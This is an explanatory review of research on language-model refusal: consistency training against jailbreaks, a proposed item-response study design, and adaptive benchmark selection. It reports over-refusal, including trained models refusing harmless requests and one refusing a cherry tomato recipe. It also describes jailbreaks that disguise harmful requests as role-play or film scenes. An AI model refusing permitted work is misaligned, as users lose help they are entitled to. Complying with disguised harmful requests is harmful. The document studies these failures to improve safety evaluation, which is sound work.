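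Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded plainly but answered when they were disguised, for example as role-play. One method trained the model to give the disguised request the same response it had given to the plain one. A second method trained the model to bring its activations on the disguised request closer to those on the plain one, by reducing the squared distance between them.

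The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreak-style prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, counting every response that didn't fulfil a harmful request as a refusal.

| Training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 98.1% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
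| Matching responses | 8.4% | 73.1% | 1.99 | −0.38 |
| Matching activations | 24.0% | 95.2% | 2.37 | 0.48 |

Matching responses made Gemini much safer against jailbreaks, but apparently by lowering its threshold for refusing (c). It was no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′). The small differences in d′ mean little, because there were only 105 harmless prompts and the untrained model refused just two of them. The change in c is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

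The results for the four smaller Gemma models are more favourable. By the same calculation, matching responses lowered their thresholds by 0.5 to 0.8 and raised their sensitivity by 0.2 to 0.6, so they may have learned to recognise some disguised harm as well as to refuse more.

A shift towards refusing is expected because every training example ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues say developers would normally add harmless requests with helpful answers, and expect this to reduce the over-refusal. They also point out that the method copies whatever the model does with the plain request. If the model answers a harmful request when asked plainly, consistency training could make it answer other versions of that request too.

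Consistent responses are poor evidence that a model has learned to process two requests the same way. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. As the model's responses to the two versions of a question became more similar, its activations for them became less similar.

Han and colleagues tried to make the training carry over better to new cases. In their method, the model writes a response to the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores it. For each token, the score is

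δ = ln p(token | disguised request) − ln p(token | plain request),

where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. If the model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.005, δ is ln 100, or 4.6. The training reduces such gaps. Because the model learns from its own current responses, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes instead of imitating a fixed set of refusals.

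The researchers tested the method on new harmful requests, using an attacker they had trained separately against each model. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 97% of the requests on average. After training on fixed responses, they succeeded on about 12% for Qwen3 4B and 4% for Qwen3 8B. With the new method, they succeeded on 0% and 1%, respectively.

For gpt-oss 20B, the two methods were about equally good at stopping jailbreak attacks, but the model trained on fixed responses refused many more harmless requests. Its accuracy also fell below 10% on three tests of general ability. Measuring only resistance to jailbreaks would have revealed neither problem.

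A model that resists jailbreaks may also be ignoring information that ought to count. One of the paper's examples pairs a plain request for a phishing script with a disguised request for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim into revealing bank details. The trained model refuses to write the film scene, and the researchers count this as the right result. But a screenwriter could send the same message for honest reasons. Whoever built the training pairs had to decide that the stated purpose made no difference to the harm, and the model learns that decision whether or not it was correct.

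The best test of judgement on new cases used safety warnings. Han and colleagues trained models on facts such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes, then tested them on facts from other areas of safety. Their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and equally well on the third. On harmless requests from the same areas, two models did at least as well as before training, so they had not simply become more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B's score on these requests fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal on a few facts.

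Even here, a model could learn something other than the intended lesson. During training, the frozen copy had instructions to answer the question, include the safety information and not refuse. Yet when the researchers asked a trained model for the cherry tomato snack, it began with an apology and refused to give the recipe.

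## A study design that could separate the views

Researchers have mostly studied the number of traits, the effect of wording and the fairness of items separately, using different models, requests and judges. When their results conflict, it is hard to tell which of those differences is responsible. A single study could address all three questions with one set of responses. The design described here, including its sample sizes and cut-offs, is only an illustration.

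### Requests and wordings

The researchers start with 60 harmful requests and write a harmless counterpart to each, keeping as many of the same words as they can. Half of the pairs are direct requests and half are embedded in longer scenarios, and both halves cover the same topics of harm. The researchers leave out copyright requests because a model can pass them without refusing. They choose all 120 requests for their content, before any model has answered them.

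Next, the researchers define the population of wordings to which the results should apply. A wording is a recipe that works for any request. It combines a register (plain, technical or colloquial), a sentence form (question, instruction or statement of need) and one of four writers, who may be people or language models. That makes 36 recipes. The researchers draw six at random and apply each to every request, which gives 720 prompts. Because the draw is random, the results can also give some evidence about the other 30 recipes.

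The recipe includes the writer because writers differ. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints in the voices of 36 personas. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variation in scores for the same complaint. The number six comes from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters that recommends six to ten paraphrases of an instruction. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the effect of wording, while paraphrases that change the task exaggerate it.

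Two people who haven't seen any responses then compare each prompt with the original request. They judge whether it asks for the same thing and suggests the same purpose, and the writer rewrites any prompt that fails either test. This check matters most for the technical register, which may imply that the user is an expert. The same two people also rate how much harm a full answer could do and note whether the prompt contains an alarming word.

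### Models, repeats and judges

The study tests forty models, with no more than one from each base model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead limited overlap by choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Applying that rule to this study's refusals would be a mistake. Two unrelated models may refuse the same requests because they have the same trait, and dropping one of them would make refusal look less unified than it is. The researchers should check for overlap on a separate set of prompts.

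With 40 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between models runs from 0.67 to 1.65 times the estimate, compared with 0.55 to 2.4 times for 16 models.

Each model answers every prompt five times, each time in a new conversation, which gives 144,000 responses and a noise floor for every prompt. The researchers also need to check that each repeat is a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), judge models scored the same answers repeatedly, but 99.8% of the repeats were at first stored copies of an earlier response. If Anand hadn't noticed this, the paper would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

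Two judge models from different developers label every response. They are given the original request instead of the rewording, so the rewording can't directly influence their labels. The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

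Two judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general, so the researchers run the whole analysis once with each judge's labels and accept a result only if it holds both times. They also have two people label 1,000 of the responses, spread across the wordings, to look for errors that both judges make.

### One equation for every response

For model m, request i and wording k, the analysis uses

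log-odds of refusal = θₘ − bᵢ + wₖ + vᵢₖ + sₘₖ + tₘᵢ.

| Term | Specific to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | General readiness to refuse |
| b | Request | Difficulty, which is higher for requests that models rarely refuse |
| w | Wording | Effect of the wording on all models and requests |
| v | Request and wording | Extra effect of the wording on one request, in all models |
| s | Model and wording | Extra effect of the wording on one model, across requests |
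| t | Model and request | A model's own tendency to refuse one request more or less than expected |

Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has b = −0.5, with the other terms at zero. The log-odds of refusal are 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. A new wording with w = −0.4, v = −0.3 and s = −0.8 lowers the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.50. If s were zero, the probability would be 0.69.

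The repeated responses make it possible to include a seventh term for how one model reacts to one wording of one request. Any of the wording terms could have contributed to o3's different answers to the two firework prompts, but data from one model and one request can't separate their effects.

This is a form of explanatory item response theory. Ordinary IRT estimates how difficult each item is, while an explanatory model also uses properties of the items and respondents to predict the responses. De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, show how to fit such models with general regression software. Their example is a questionnaire on verbal aggression with 316 respondents. Each of its 24 items pairs one of four frustrating situations with one of three reactions, and asks either whether respondents would want to react that way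 or whether they actually would. When someone else is to blame, as when a bus fails to stop, a typical respondent has an 85% chance of saying they would want to curse. The chance of saying they actually would curse is 73%, a drop of 0.71 in log-odds.

The refusal study can use rated harm and the presence of an alarming word as predictors in the same way, to test whether refusals depend on harm or on surface cues.

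The ten-language study by Zhang and colleagues already uses a similar equation, with languages in place of wordings. Its τ corresponds to v and its δ to s. The equation has no counterpart to t, so the study can't show whether models differ in which requests they refuse within a language.

The regression software can't estimate discrimination, because discrimination multiplies θ and the software only adds terms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks. The additive equation will put such variation into t even when there is only one trait. Researchers should therefore fit a version of the equation that includes discrimination before treating a large t as evidence of several traits.

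### What each view predicts

| View | Terms that should be large | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | θ | Separate traits predict hidden responses clearly better |
| Several traits | t, with similar values for requests of the same kind | t is small or has no pattern |
| Proper range | θ, on harmful and harmless requests alike | Strict models refuse no more harmless requests than lenient ones |
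| Reaction to wording | v, s and the seventh term | Refusals follow the rated harm and hardly change with the wording |

A large w or v alone does not rule out a trait, because the order of the models can stay the same. Large values of s or the seventh term are stronger evidence against a trait because they can change that order.

The one-trait and proper-range views both predict a large θ, so the sizes of the terms can't separate them, but the harmless counterparts show how often stricter models refuse harmless requests. They also reveal sensitivity, the part of t that raises a model's refusals of all harmful requests relative to harmless ones.

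The researchers should publish their analysis code and cut-offs before collecting any responses. They could count direct and scenario requests as separate traits only if separating them improves held-out log-loss by at least 0.01. The corresponding gap in the HarmBench audit was 0.015 after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items. The researchers could also call wording a serious threat to rankings if the variance of s is more than a tenth of the variance of θ.

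A cut-off also has to allow for what chance alone would produce. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to measure language models' stated preferences about matters such as shutdown and memory loss. Hung attributed 87.6% of the variance that distinguished the models to combinations of model, format and outcome. On simulated data with no effect of format, the same calculation still gave values of up to 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung had committed to reporting any result in that range as null. The refusal study needs a similar simulation with s set to zero.

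### Why more items can't repair a single wording

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with how well a score would hold up under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Researchers first estimate how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. They then use those estimates to predict the reliability of designs that they haven't run. For ranking models, the generalizability coefficient is

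V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/n_w + V(model × item)/n_i + V(residual)/(n_i · n_w)],

where V is a variance, n_w is the number of wordings and n_i is the number of items, each of which appears in every wording. Here an item means a request, whatever its wording. The terms b, w and v don't appear, because they affect all models equally. They would matter for estimating an absolute refusal rate.

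Suppose the variances are 1.0 for models, 0.1 for model by wording, 0.6 for model by item and 1.0 for the residual, which includes chance variation between runs. These figures are invented. With 200 items in one wording, the coefficient is

1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.003 + 0.005) = 0.90.

With 50 items in four wordings, which is also 200 prompts, it is

1 / (1 + 0.025 + 0.012 + 0.005) = 0.96.

| Items | Wordings | Total prompts | Coefficient |
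|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.91 |

Using ten times as many items in a single wording barely raises the coefficient, because the model-by-wording variance of 0.1 is divided only by the number of wordings. A model that is unusually lenient towards the benchmark's style will be lenient on every new item in that style. Even with infinitely many items, the coefficient can't exceed 1/1.1, or 0.91.

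Anand derived the same kind of ceiling for judges and measured it on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' general abilities. With a single judge from a varied panel of nine, adding items could not raise the coefficient above 0.60. When the judge came from only the panel's six current models, the ceiling was just under 0.80.

The advantage of using several wordings depends on the variances. If the model-by-wording variance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 200-item and 50-item designs would both give a coefficient of 0.98, so the extra wordings would not help. The residual variance matters less. For a single yes-or-no response, it is fixed at 3.29 on the log-odds scale, as *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) notes in a similar analysis. Using that value instead of 1.0 lowers the coefficients only to 0.89 and 0.95.

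The coefficient also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the researcher is interested only in the benchmark's one wording, a model's reaction to that wording is part of what the benchmark measures, and the coefficient for 200 items is 1.1/1.108, or 0.99. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A high split-half correlation, such as the 0.995 for refusal levels on MultiJail, supports only claims about the benchmark's own wordings, because both halves use the same ones.

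No study has published these variances for refusal across a defined population of wordings. In Hung's study of preferences, the coefficient was 0.348 for an average over five formats, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The coefficient for refusal may be much higher, because Hung's formats ranged from forced choices to exchange rates and so differed far more than paraphrases do. Hung's main analysis also covered only five models, because the other three gave too many unusable answers.

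### Choosing items by their information

Once researchers have estimated the item parameters, they can shorten the test by choosing items with high statistical information. An adaptive test chooses them separately for each model. It starts with the most informative item at θ = 0, perhaps one with a = 2 and b = 0. If the model refuses, the estimate of θ rises to about 0.52, assuming a standard normal prior. The next item is the one with the most information at 0.52, and the test continues in this way until it reaches a set length.

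*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* compared this method with choosing items at random. The table shows how closely each short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models not used in the fitting.

| Benchmark | Items asked | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
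| SafetyBench | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection helped greatly on two of these benchmarks and not at all on HarmBench. On SafetyBench it did worse than random selection, perhaps because the researchers had to estimate parameters for more than 11,000 items from only 19 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the advantage also shrinks as tests get longer. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively selected items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of their eight benchmarks.

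Selecting items for high discrimination can make a trait look more unified than it is, because items that depend on a second trait correlate less with the overall θ and tend to be dropped. Suppose a benchmark has 70 direct requests that depend on one trait and 30 scenario requests that depend on another. The two traits correlate at 0.5, and every item correlates at 0.6 with its own trait. Each direct request will then correlate at about 0.58 with the total score, and each scenario request at about 0.45. If a researcher keeps the 25 items that correlate most with the total, all 25 will be direct requests, and a factor analysis of them will show one trait.

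Some published methods select items in this way for good reasons. To find mislabelled items, Land and Bikel set their ability scale using only items that agreed with the models' overall ordering, then brought the rest back. Anand screened items by how much they separated systems, which raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.70 in a small pilot. Neither result can support the claim that the items measure one thing, because the selection favoured items that make this appear true.

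The refusal study should therefore use all 120 requests to determine how many traits there are. Adaptive selection would also give different models different requests, so the researchers could not compare every model on every wording. Adaptive selection is more useful afterwards, for monitoring new models with a separate short test for each trait. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one pooled test instead of a truthfulness test with the same number of items, the rank correlation with the full TruthfulQA results fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

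### Cost and limits

The full design needs 144,000 responses and 288,000 judge labels. At an average of one cent per call, that would cost $4,320. If each human judgement takes two minutes, checking the prompts and labelling 1,000 responses would take the two people about 115 hours between them.

The easiest way to reduce the number of responses is to collect fewer repeats. In Kishore's simulated data, running one configuration five times instead of once raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. The researchers could collect five responses for a random fifth of the combinations of model and prompt, and one for the rest. This would cut the number of responses to 51,840 and still give a noise floor. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the sources of variance before choosing these numbers. In the AILuminate data, using three judges with three versions of their instructions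 reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A much larger design with eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%.

Some limits would remain even with a larger budget. The 36 recipes reflect how the researchers think people might phrase a request, and real users may write differently. Every prompt is a single message without tools, and models may recognise it as part of a test. The harm ratings depend on who makes them. Even large differences in θ would not show what causes refusal inside any one model.

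Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. A better estimate of θ would not show this either. In a March 2026 publication, NIST researchers describe a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. Developers could compare θ with how often their models refuse in actual conversations, but they would first have to match the conversations by content. Different products attract different users, and a model that refuses more in practice may simply receive more harmful requests.
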